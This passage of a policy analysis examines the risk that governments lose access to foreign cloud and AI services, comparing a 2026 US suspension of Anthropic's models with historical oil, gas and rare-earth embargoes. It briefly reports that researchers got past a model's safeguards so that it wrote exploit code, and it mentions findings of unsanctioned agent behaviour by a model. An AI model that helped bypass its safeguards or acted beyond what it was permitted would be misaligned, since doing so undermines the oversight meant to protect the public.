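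Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. The Commerce Department's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond (Key, 2026, *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost the models too. Like Microsoft in the Nayara case, Anthropic cut off more people than the rule named, though Anthropic had an explicit order and Microsoft apparently did not. The order came as a private letter, so the public knows its terms mainly from Anthropic, which objected to it (Ghaffary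 and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*).

The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the researchers' concerns to the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Nothing public suggests that Jassy asked for a ban, which was likely to cost Amazon money because it sells Claude through its cloud and owns part of Anthropic.

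Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, everything in the Amazon report that the order denied to foreigners was available to them elsewhere. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, found Fable's original safeguards extremely strong. If the centre confirmed this publicly, it would be awkward for the department.

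The government also had an argument. Anthropic concedes that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it calls Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. An official who received the Amazon report couldn't know that weekend whether it described a minor problem or the beginning of a major one. That argument justifies a short pause better than a rule based on nationality, since an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as well as a foreign one.

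On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). These were more than 100 American companies and institutions (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests.

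Anthropic also promised Washington earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and computing power for government testing. Some of this extended existing work between the two sides, but the government still ended the 18 days with more influence over Anthropic's later releases than before. Some officials had little sympathy for the company. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that some things mattered more than "pre-IPO valuation", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. But hostility to Anthropic is a weak explanation for the order, because the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he supported safety testing but did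 not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

Foreign governments lost access to Fable and Mythos 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order covered them along with foreign companies and individuals. The practical effect was small, because Fable had been out for only three days and few organisations had Mythos 5. Anthropic's other models kept running, so a ministry that used an older Claude model to summarise documents would not have been affected.

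It is less clear when foreign users regained access to Mythos 5. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick said that exporting the model no longer required a licence. On the same day, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. An update on 1 July said that access to both models was restored, but did not mention those partners. Anthropic still seems to have wanted the US government's agreement before giving foreigners its strongest cybersecurity model, even though it no longer needed a licence.

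### Which governments get Mythos

Anthropic chose the first recipients of Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos that it offered through Project Glasswing in April 2026. About 50 organisations, including the National Security Agency, had access that spring, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also received Mythos at the April launch.

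When Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to its Mythos model, the White House objected. An official cited the risk of misuse and a shortage of computing power at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. American agencies also used the model, so a shortage could have slowed their work. The press accounts describe an objection, not a legal order. The objection did not prevent expansion for long, since about 200 firms had access by early June.

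Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, at first only to vetted American organisations. AISI did not get to test it before release, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for this. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, citing the Financial Times, notes that nobody had confirmed the suspicion and that Anthropic declined to comment. A general American ban seemed unlikely at the time, because OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra days earlier.

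Later reports seemed to support the suspicion. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get new models from either company. The White House's cyber office had reportedly asked developers to hold them back from the institute until American agencies had tested them. AISI's director said that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

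If these reports are right, Anthropic formally decides who gets Mythos, but the White House can usually stop it from granting access. Washington may not need a legal order to do so. After June, Anthropic knew that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market in an afternoon, so it had a strong reason to comply with an informal request. Anthropic may also have had its own reasons for starting with American customers. Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published a list of the foreign governments that have Mythos.

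Leaving AISI out was a refusal rather than a cutoff, but it is harder to challenge than the June order. Britain could ask for an exemption from that order, which eventually ended. An informal White House request to a company has no published terms, and a foreign government can't apply for a licence under it. Anthropic also had no duty to give AISI the model.

The gap between American and foreign users may be growing. On 1 December, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted cybersecurity teams in the American public sector, through an Amazon cloud region for government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). By their own count, some participants in the earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July. Anthropic has not said how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. Booz Allen, a government contractor,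 said one analyst using Mythos Preview had reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months.

Foreign governments share some of the benefit because they run much of the same commercial software and receive the same patches. But nobody in the American programme is likely to check the code that Britain's tax authority wrote for itself. Excluding AISI also removes an independent examiner, which had recently published findings about what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5.

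In August the Financial Times reported that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models. The European Commission had already said in June that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

### How rare, and how often service returns

| Case | Whose rule or decision | Who lost service | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT, 2018 | United States | Some Iranian banks | No general return |
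| Adobe, 2019 | United States | Users in Venezuela | Within weeks |
| Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022 | United States and Britain | A Dutch bank with a Russian parent | No, it went bankrupt |
| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | United States | One official | No return reported |
| Satellite images, 2025 | United States | Ukraine | Within about a week |
| Nayara, 2025 | European Union | An Indian refiner | Within days |
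| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | United States | Every customer | Fable after 19 days, foreign access to Mythos unclear |

The United States prompted six of the seven cutoffs, one of them jointly with Britain. Service returned at least partly in four cases. Adobe's and Anthropic's affected customers were mostly bystanders, and once the company and the government had agreed on what the rule required, neither had a reason to keep them out. Washington did mean to isolate the Iranian banks and Khan. The exception is Nayara, which the EU had listed by name but which still recovered its email, perhaps because a court in its home country could act against Microsoft.

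The real number of cases is higher than seven in eight years. Christakis also mentions GitHub's restrictions in Iran and Google's break with the Chinese phone maker Huawei, and a small company that loses its account because of a sanctions list seldom makes the news. Service was restored in four of the seven cases, but that rate may be too optimistic for an ordinary customer, because cases that lead to a lawsuit or a diplomatic row are the most likely to end in restored service.

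In none of the seven did a foreign order shut down a national government's ordinary cloud. Suppose that 30 allied governments have relied on American clouds for those eight years and that none has suffered such an order. That makes 240 government-years without one. If the true risk were 1.25% a year for each government, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.9875²⁴⁰ ≈ 5%

so the risk has probably been below 1.25% a year, and less than the 2% assumed earlier for Britain's tax contract. The calculation treats each government's risk as separate and assumes that the future will resemble the past. Advocates of independence doubt that it will, and the June order gives them some support on the other assumption, because a single letter cut off every foreign government at once.

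## What oil, gas and mineral embargoes show

States withheld oil, gas and minerals from one another long before they could withhold AI models, so there are more results to examine. Buyers usually found other supplies, though this sometimes took years, and most kept the policies the supplier disliked.

### Who depends on whom

The economist Albert Hirschman published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* in 1945. Its central idea, the influence effect, is that a country gains power over a trading partner when an interruption of their trade would hurt the partner more. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's, so stopping the trade would have had little effect on Germany. The book received little attention at first, according to the economist Barry Eichengreen, but its ideas have returned with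 the renewed interest in trade as a weapon.

Besides the size of the trade, Hirschman considered how long and painful adjusting to its loss would be, and how strongly businesses that depended on it would press their own government to keep it going. A ministry's staff and contractors, having built their work around one cloud, might similarly press for a concession.

The Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes a recent test of Hirschman's predictions by the economists David Yang and Ernest Liu. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners and the United States has less than expected for the size of its economy. But a measure based on trade might understate American power over computing, because a cloud subscription costs little compared with the damage its loss can do.

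*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at whole networks instead of pairs of countries. Businesses tend to join the network that most others already use, so money and information come to flow through a few hubs. Companies build hubs for efficiency, but the state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. They point out that oil has no such hub because there are many sellers and the market has "no single point of control".

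A state also needs the right laws and agencies. When Farrell and Newman wrote, the United States could collect huge quantities of data from its internet companies, but they thought it had no institution that could make those companies cut other countries off. That judgment was outdated within months, when sanctions led Adobe to announce that it would withdraw from Venezuela. The June 2026 order against Anthropic later used export controls to close a hosted model to every foreigner.

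### The Arab oil embargo

On 17 October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers decided to cut output by 5% a month until Israel left the territory it had occupied since 1967. They also embargoed the United States and the Netherlands, which they saw as pro-Israeli, and in early November they increased the general cut to 25%. By December the world outside the communist bloc had lost about 4.4 million barrels a day, or roughly 9% of its supply.

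The embargo on particular countries did not cut off their oil. International oil companies sent Arab oil to countries that were not embargoed and diverted oil from elsewhere to the Americans and the Dutch, which spread the shortage fairly evenly. The buyers found substitutes within weeks, but the price of oil rose from about $2.90 a barrel before the war to $11.65 in January 1974.

Most of the producers lifted the embargo on the United States on 18 March 1974 and on the Netherlands in July, while Israel still held most of the territory. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, counts the embargo as a failure because neither target changed its policy towards Israel. The study he criticises had counted it as a success.

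The 1973 oil embargo may have had a limited political effect. In November 1973 the European Community and Japan both called on Israel to withdraw, and the producers then eased their treatment of most European countries and later of Japan. The embargo also gave the United States a reason to hurry its mediation, which led to a partial Israeli withdrawal from the Suez Canal in January 1974. But it is much easier for a government to issue a statement than to change its policy, and the United States had its own reasons to want the ceasefire to hold.

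Importers founded the International Energy Agency in November 1974 to prepare for the next embargo. It requires members to hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports.

### Russian gas

Gas is harder to reroute because a pipeline connects particular sellers to particular buyers. On 1 January 2006 Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, stopped supplying Ukraine, which had refused a price increase from $50 to $230 per thousand cubic metres. Ukraine had elected a pro-Western president a year earlier, so many people saw a political motive as well as a commercial one. Ukraine had leverage too, since about 80% of Russia's gas exports to Europe crossed its territory. Gas pressure fell in several European countries, and within four days the two sides settled on a price of $95 for a mixture of Russian and cheaper Central Asian gas.

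The 2009 dispute was worse. Gazprom cut off Ukraine on 1 January over debts and prices, and from 7 January no Russian gas reached Europe through Ukraine for almost two weeks. Each side blamed the other. Ukraine used stored gas, but Bulgaria, which had no part in the dispute, was hit harder because it had little storage and no other pipeline supply. Factories there shut and homes went without heating in midwinter.

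In 2009 Ukraine accepted a ten-year contract with prices tied to oil. Russia's clearest political gain came in April 2010, when a new Ukrainian president extended the lease on Russia's naval base in Crimea by 25 years in return for cheaper gas. A supplier can sometimes get more by discounting a price that the customer cannot escape than by stopping the supply.

Ukraine stopped buying gas directly from Russia in November 2015, almost ten years after the first cutoff. It bought from companies in the EU instead, though much of that gas originally came from Russia.

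In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia demanded that "unfriendly" countries pay for gas through a scheme that converted their money into roubles. Gazprom cut off buyers that refused, first in Poland and Bulgaria on 27 April and then in Finland, the Netherlands and Denmark. Several large customers, including Italy's Eni, opened the accounts that Russia wanted. Gazprom still reduced the flow through Nord Stream, its main pipeline to Germany, to 40% of capacity in June, 20% in July and nothing by September, blaming faulty turbines and sanctions. By then European governments had little reason to give in, because none could be confident that doing so would bring the gas back.

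The EU imported about 150 billion cubic metres of Russian gas in 2021, 80 billion in 2022 and 43 billion in 2023. It made up most of the difference with liquefied gas shipments, more Norwegian gas and lower consumption. Germany opened its first floating import terminal in December 2022, less than a year after deciding to build one, which is quick for heavy infrastructure. But replacing Russian gas was very expensive. Gas prices passed €300 per megawatt-hour in August 2022, more than ten times their usual level, and governments spent hundreds of billions of euros to shield households and businesses.

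Stored gas gave Europe time. By November 2022 it held about 95 billion cubic metres, which would have covered the loss of all Russian supplies for

95 ÷ 150 × 12 ≈ 7.6 months

at the 2021 rate. EU governments kept their sanctions and went on arming Ukraine. In January 2026 the EU adopted a law to end Russian gas imports by late 2027, so Gazprom lost its best customers without getting the change of policy that Russia presumably wanted. Europe, though, now buys more than half of its liquefied gas from the United States, which is also the home state of its main cloud providers.

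### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals used in strong magnets, lasers and electronics. China mined about 97% of them in 2010. On 7 September that year, a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. About two weeks later, The New York Times reported that China had stopped rare earth shipments to Japan, which the Chinese government denied. On 24 September, Japanese prosecutors announced the captain's release.

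The evidence that the embargo secured his release is poor. Traders described delays at Chinese ports until November, but later studies of Japanese customs data found no clear collapse in imports. China had already cut its worldwide export quota for the year by about 40% in July, before the collision. Japan released him within a couple of days of the report, too soon for any factory to run out of rare earths. Fear of a shortage may therefore have contributed to the decision, but an actual shortage cannot have. China had also put pressure on Japan in other ways, by detaining four Japanese businessmen and breaking off official contacts.

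Japan then spent heavily on recycling, on magnets that need less of the scarcest metals, and on Lynas, an Australian mining company. Japan's reliance on China for rare earths fell from about 90% to about 60% over the next decade. That drop overstates Japan's progress, because Lynas did not produce separated dysprosium, a metal that helps magnets withstand heat, until May 2025.

China had a clearer success in 2025. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. In May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year before, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory for a week. Washington and Beijing reached an understanding in June. China promised to approve licences, and the United States lifted its recent restrictions on exports of several products, including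 chip-design software.

On 9 October China announced much broader rules. Foreign manufacturers would have needed its permission to export some goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks later the two governments agreed a truce under which China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026. The United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

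The April licence requirement stayed in force during the truce, so China could still slow deliveries without announcing anything. In January 2026, after a dispute over Taiwan, China also banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces.

China's 2025 controls are the best evidence among these cases that a supplier can extract concessions from a powerful state. But they were part of a bargain in which each side threatened the other, so Washington's concessions can't all be attributed to them. China's demand was also limited. It wanted the United States to withdraw measures that were mostly a few months old, which Washington could do without abandoning an ally or a war.

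Licensing also gave China information, because applicants had to say what they were making and for whom. Many companies complained about handing over trade secrets. China thus had both powers that Farrell and Newman describe, although rare earths are goods, not a communications network.

### How often economic pressure succeeds

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) compiled the best-known count of successful sanctions. They studied 174 cases between 1914 and 2000, which gave 204 observations because some cases had several targets, goals or phases. They gave each observation two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the state imposing sanctions got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted an observation as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, so a partial result to which sanctions made a modest contribution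 (3 × 3) counts as a success.

| Goal | Successes | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime, or democratisation | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening an opponent's military | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All | 70 | 204 | 34% |

Pape reviewed an earlier edition, which listed 40 of its 115 cases as successes, and accepted five of them. He argued that an invasion, a coup or another use or threat of force had decided the outcome in 18 of the other 35. He found no meaningful concession by the target in eight, classed six as trade disputes, and could not decide whether the last three were successes. His five successes are about 4% of the 115 cases, or 6% of the 85 that he thought belonged in the study.

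The two counts differ mainly because they measure different things. Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions contributed to a result, so a case can count as a success even if armies also took part. Pape asks what sanctions achieve on their own, and credits them only if nothing else explains the result better. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the book with Hufbauer, responded in the journal that had published Pape's article, and *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* continued the dispute.

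The Suez crisis shows how much depends on that choice. Clayton and colleagues attribute Britain's withdrawal to American pressure on the pound, while Pape credits a Soviet nuclear threat. Many historians think the run on the pound mattered more, so Pape is probably too strict here. But he is surely right to remove the 1925 Greek case, in which the League of Nations had rejected sanctions and threatened to send ships.

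Pape's question is more relevant to a company deciding whether to cut off a government, since the company has no army. Even the higher count gives little reason to expect a cutoff to stop a war. But both studies suggest that small demands succeed more often. The Arab League, which failed to change American policy in 1973, persuaded Canada in 1979 to keep its embassy in Tel Aviv instead of moving it to Jerusalem. Pape counts the Canadian case among his five successes.

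Heavier economic damage doesn't reliably make embargoes succeed either. Pape found no statistically significant link between a target's economic loss and its willingness to concede. Iraq lost 48% of its national income for more than five years and still held out. Governments find substitutes, appeal to national pride, and shift the losses onto people with little political power. A government that lost its cloud services might similarly keep its army's systems running and delay restoring those of the benefits office.

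Hufbauer and colleagues also find that friends and close trading partners give in more often than adversaries, because they have more to lose. This should worry America's allies, which use American clouds far more than its enemies do. But Farrell and Newman argue that if Washington abuses its position, its West European allies are also the most likely to control important hubs themselves or to be able to set up credible alternatives.

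### Where computing is different

Neither count includes a state that lost its main cloud provider. Three of the conditions that helped oil and gas buyers are weaker or absent in computing.

| Supply | When a cutoff starts to hurt | What the customer can store | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | After weeks | At least 90 days of net imports, for IEA members | Weeks, at a higher price |
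| Pipeline gas | Hours to months, depending on storage | Months of supply in Europe, little in Bulgaria in 2009 | About two years for most of the EU's Russian gas |
| Rare earths | After weeks or months | Whatever manufacturers have bought ahead | Over ten years, and still incomplete |
| Hosted cloud or AI model | Within minutes | Copies of data, but not the service | Days for a simple use, months or years for a complex one |
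| Installed model weights | Gradually, as the model ages | The model itself | Not urgent |

The largest difference between these embargoes and a cloud or AI cutoff is that a country can stockpile oil but can't store cloud service for later use. Installed model weights are a partial exception, because the customer already has the model. For everything else, the closest equivalent to an oil reserve is a second system that is ready to take over. Unlike oil, which can sit in a salt cavern for years, that system needs constant patching and testing even while idle.

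Unlike a gas supplier, the provider of a hosted service also holds its customer's data. When Gazprom closed a pipeline, Bulgaria lost only future gas. If a provider closes a ministry's cloud account, the ministry may lose its files as well as the service. Recent copies held elsewhere remove most of this extra danger, provided the ministry can read them without the provider's encryption keys.

The third difference is that access to cloud and AI services is harder to resell than oil. Embargoed oil in effect still reached the Americans and the Dutch because barrels are largely interchangeable and traders could swap them. A cloud provider knows its account holders and can close one ministry's account while still serving other offices. Someone could still buy access to a model through a front company, but a government would be unwise to rely on such an arrangement to run its hospitals.

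In other respects computing customers are better off. Replacing a rare earth supplier means opening mines and refineries, while a replacement model may already exist, and anyone can download some good ones within hours. Adapting everything connected to the old model takes longer. The Pentagon allowed six months for removing Claude and overran. That is still much faster than Japan's progress with rare earths. Building a national cloud would take longer than replacing a model because it needs data centres, chips and engineers.

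An oil producer can also profit from its own embargo. If Arab producers sold 25% less oil at four times the price, their income would have been

0.75 × 4 = 3

times as high as before. A cloud company that cuts off one government just loses a customer, since the others don't pay more. It therefore has less reason to start a cutoff and less money to sustain one. This restraint is weaker when a state gives the order, because the company bears most of the cost.

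Time matters in computing cutoffs as it does in commodity embargoes. In January 2009, Ukraine had gas in storage and could argue about prices while Bulgaria went cold. A customer that relies on hosted computing and has not prepared for a cutoff is in Bulgaria's position or a worse one, so a cutoff might win a small concession in the first days that an oil embargo could not win in months. Nothing in the record suggests that it would make a government abandon a war or a policy it considers vital. After the first shock, the customer would start to do what Japan and the EU did, which would weaken the supplier's next threat.

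## How the power to cut off can be limited

Japan and the EU each prepared for another embargo only after suffering one. A government that rents its computing can prepare before its first cutoff, but no single safeguard covers every kind of cutoff.

### What a buyer can do

| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it leaves exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier kept ready | Withdrawal by one company | An order that binds both suppliers | Spare capacity, constant testing |
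| Model weights on the customer's machines | Any remote shutdown | The end of updates and new models | Hardware and engineers |
| Keys that only the customer holds | Foreign data demands, locked backups | Loss of the service itself | Managing the keys safely |
| Code in escrow | A supplier that fails or ends support | Sudden loss of a hosted service | Fees, staff who can maintain the code |
| Tested exit plan | Every kind, by shortening the outage | The first days of any cutoff | Staff time and some disruption |
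| Notice and transition periods | Disputes over price or policy | Sanctions and emergency orders | Probably a higher price |

A second supplier kept ready is expensive, so it helps to work out what one is worth. The hypothetical ministry in the first section loses $2 million a day without its cloud, and a standby supplier cuts its outage from 90 days to 10. That saves $160 million per cutoff. If the yearly risk is 1.25%, the rough upper limit that the record of foreign orders suggests, the standby is worth about

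$160 million × 1.25% = $2 million a year

which is the cost of one day without the cloud. The ministry might sensibly pay more, because a standby also covers ordinary breakdowns and makes it harder for the first supplier to raise its price. It can also duplicate only what cannot wait. If payments and hospital records are a fifth of its computing but cause three-quarters of the daily loss, a standby for those alone would save $120 million of the $160 million.

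Holding a model's weights protects a government from being cut off by a company or a foreign state, but the government has to buy enough hardware for its busiest hour. If that hour brings four times the average load, three-quarters of the machines sit idle on average. Developers also rarely hand over the weights of their best models, so many governments would have to use a weaker model that anyone can download.

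Customer-held keys mainly protect data, and a customer that loses its keys loses the data too. Microsoft also sells "confidential computing", which decrypts files only inside a sealed part of the processor that the customer controls. This lets programs work on files that Microsoft can't read, but the programs run on Microsoft's machines, so Microsoft can still stop them.

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds a copy of the supplier's source code and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. Rijkswaterstaat asked Broadcom for source code after the dispute had begun, and an escrow clause would have settled years earlier whether it could get the code. The code is of little use without engineers who can build and repair it.

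An exit plan is the cheapest of these safeguards, but staff have to test it. Untested plans tend to fail because they overlook something, such as a login system that depends on the closed account. In a useful test, staff restore the previous night's backup on another supplier's machines and run the payroll from it, without using anything from the first supplier.

A notice period must be long enough for the government to move its systems elsewhere, and it does not protect against a sanctions order.

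### What Schleswig-Holstein's move cost

Schleswig-Holstein, a state in northern Germany, has published unusually detailed figures on leaving a large supplier. In April 2024 its cabinet decided to replace Microsoft's office software with LibreOffice, a free alternative. By late 2025 almost 80% of the government's workplaces outside the tax administration had switched, according to *Hurray! This German State Decides to Save €15 Million Each Year*, published by It's FOSS. The state also moved its email from Microsoft Exchange and Outlook to the open-source programs Open-Xchange and Thunderbird.

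The email move covered 41,500 mailboxes and nearly 139 million messages and appointments, according to slides published by DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce. It produced about 2,000 reported incidents, or one for every 21 mailboxes. Between January and August 2025, staff spent more than 16,000 hours helping colleagues adapt to the new software, equivalent to about 15 people working full-time. The slides also list dependence on Microsoft Office among the biggest difficulties.

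heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft* reports that the migration drew criticism in its early stages. The Schleswig-Holstein State Chancellery told the state parliament that some of the press coverage had been false or incomplete, though it was defending its own project.

According to heise, the state's digital ministry expects to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend €9 million on one-time investments that year. On those figures the 2026 investment pays for itself in

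9 ÷ 15 × 12 ≈ 7 months

The true period is longer because the calculation leaves out earlier spending and the hours staff lost learning new programs. Still, independence may save money where good free software exists.

Email and office documents are among the easier things to move to new software because many programs can read the same formats. Schleswig-Holstein still needed about 20 months to get most of its workplaces onto LibreOffice, and Microsoft's software kept working throughout. A government that began on the day of a cutoff would have to do the same work without its old email. The state is now much less exposed to a suspension by Microsoft or an order from Washington, but it has to find people to maintain the new software, as the International Criminal Court will with OpenDesk.

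### What the American providers promise

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to contest in court any government's order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. It said it would put this promise in its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. A board made up only of European nationals would oversee its European data centres. Microsoft would also store backup copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if a court required Microsoft to suspend services. Its president, Brad Smith, called a government order to suspend services "exceedingly unlikely" at an Atlantic Council event in Brussels.

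Microsoft's promise to sue doesn't guarantee that the service would keep running, because the company would probably have to obey an order while challenging it. Anthropic waited 27 days for its first injunction against the Pentagon's measures, and an outage of that length would cost the hypothetical ministry $54 million.

The wording also suits the most dramatic kind of cutoff better than the most likely kinds. It covers orders to suspend "cloud operations in Europe", while sanctions usually name one person or company, as they did with the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. A ministry on a sanctions list would have to argue that closing its account counts as such a suspension. The contract clause is for national governments and the Commission, so a regional government such as Schleswig-Holstein's may not get it. The partners may use the Swiss code if a court requires a suspension, but officials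 impose sanctions and export controls. Microsoft might treat a lost lawsuit as meeting that condition, but its customers would have to wait for the ruling.

In *Analysis of Microsoft's new "European digital commitments"*, Arman Borghem (2025), an adviser at the European cloud company Cleura, sees "the appearance of meaningful action" in the commitments. Cleura competes with Microsoft, but the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) also asked how much of them was theatre. The commitments still have some value, because Washington would have to expect a public lawsuit, and a government with the clause in its contract could sue Microsoft for giving in quietly.

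Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell sovereign clouds. Christakis describes several designs, which would be affected differently if the United States ordered service to be cut off.

| Design | Examples | After an American stop order |
|---|---|---|
| An American company runs a separate European cloud | Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | The machines can work without a link to the rest of the world, but Amazon still owns the operator |
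| A European company runs American software | Google with Thales in France; Microsoft with Bleu in France and Delos in Germany | The partner can probably keep the present version running, but updates may stop |
| The customer runs a disconnected copy | Google's air-gapped cloud; Microsoft 365 Local | The service continues until a licence expires or something breaks |

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has European staff, its own security centre and its own source of digital certificates. These would prevent an accidental shutdown if a cable failed or an American data centre went offline. They would be less useful if Amazon were ordered to cut off service, because its European managers would have to choose between following their owner's instructions and honouring their customers' contracts.

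Bleu, a joint venture of Capgemini and Orange, has no American owner that could order it to cut off service. However, American export controls can apply to American software anywhere, so Bleu might risk penalties if it kept using that software. SWIFT is Belgian, but it gave in to that kind of pressure over Iran. A copy of the software that runs disconnected from the provider is the hardest to stop, but the customer has to do most of the maintenance.

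### What EU law requires now

The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch providers since 12 September 2025. The provider can require at most two months' notice, and then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. During the move, it must help the customer and keep the service running. From 12 January 2027, it may not charge for switching.

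These rules are more useful before a cutoff than during one, since a provider that has suspended an account under sanctions may not be allowed to help the customer leave. They apply when a customer chooses to leave, and do not stop a provider from ending the contract.

The EU may slightly weaken its rules on switching cloud providers. Member states agreed their position on a wider set of amendments on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and will next negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* explains that services a provider has largely adapted to one customer would be exempt from most switching duties if the contract dates from 12 September 2025 or earlier. Infrastructure services would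 not get this exemption, and the ban on switching fees would remain. But a ministry that signed a ten-year contract for customised software in early 2025 might have to wait until 2035 for the full right to switch. The amendments would also clarify when a provider may charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a customer could still face a large penalty even if moving its data were free.

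### What the proposed cloud law would add

European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) addresses who controls a provider. It would sort cloud services into four levels, and public bodies would have to buy at the level their work requires.

| Level | Main requirement |
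|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data stay in the EU |
| 2 | The provider has prevented foreign states from disrupting the service |
| 3 | No foreign control, unless the Commission has approved the foreign state |
| 4 | No foreign control without exception, and control over all the software |

According to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans*, the Commission provisionally assumes that about 70% of existing public-sector workloads would sit at level 1, which doesn't require a provider to guard against a shutdown ordered from abroad. Most government computing would therefore stay exposed to such a shutdown. Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* reports that level 4 would apply to only 1% of public services.

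American companies would first meet real difficulty at Level 2. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) require a foreign-controlled provider to show that its home state cannot make it disrupt the service or obey foreign sanctions, unless EU or national law accepts those sanctions. No American company can truthfully promise to disobey American law, so a strict auditor would fail them all, but a lenient one might accept separate machines, European staff and a commitment to sue. The provider pays for the audit, but a national authority has to approve the result and other member states can object.

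Level 3 has a similar problem. The Commission may approve a foreign state only if that state has "no measures in place" to make a provider degrade or interrupt its service. Read literally, this condition rules out the United States, because American sanctions and export-control laws can force providers to cut off service. The EU would fail the same test if India adopted it, because EU sanctions led Microsoft to suspend service to Nayara.

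The proposal would also make some of the buyer's safeguards mandatory. Level 2 providers would need a migration plan in case a foreign software vendor fails or its government restricts it. Member states would have to assess their risks every two years, consider using several suppliers, and complete any move to a safer service within 12 months. Customers could claim compensation for losses caused by a provider breaking these rules. The right to compensation could matter more than the audits, because a provider deciding whether to suspend an account would have to weigh what it might owe the customer against a possible sanctions fine.

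There are large exceptions. A public body could buy outside the levels if no adequate recognised service exists, if an earlier tender attracted no suitable bids, or if complying would cost too much. The criteria don't cover hardware, so a level 4 cloud could run entirely on American chips.

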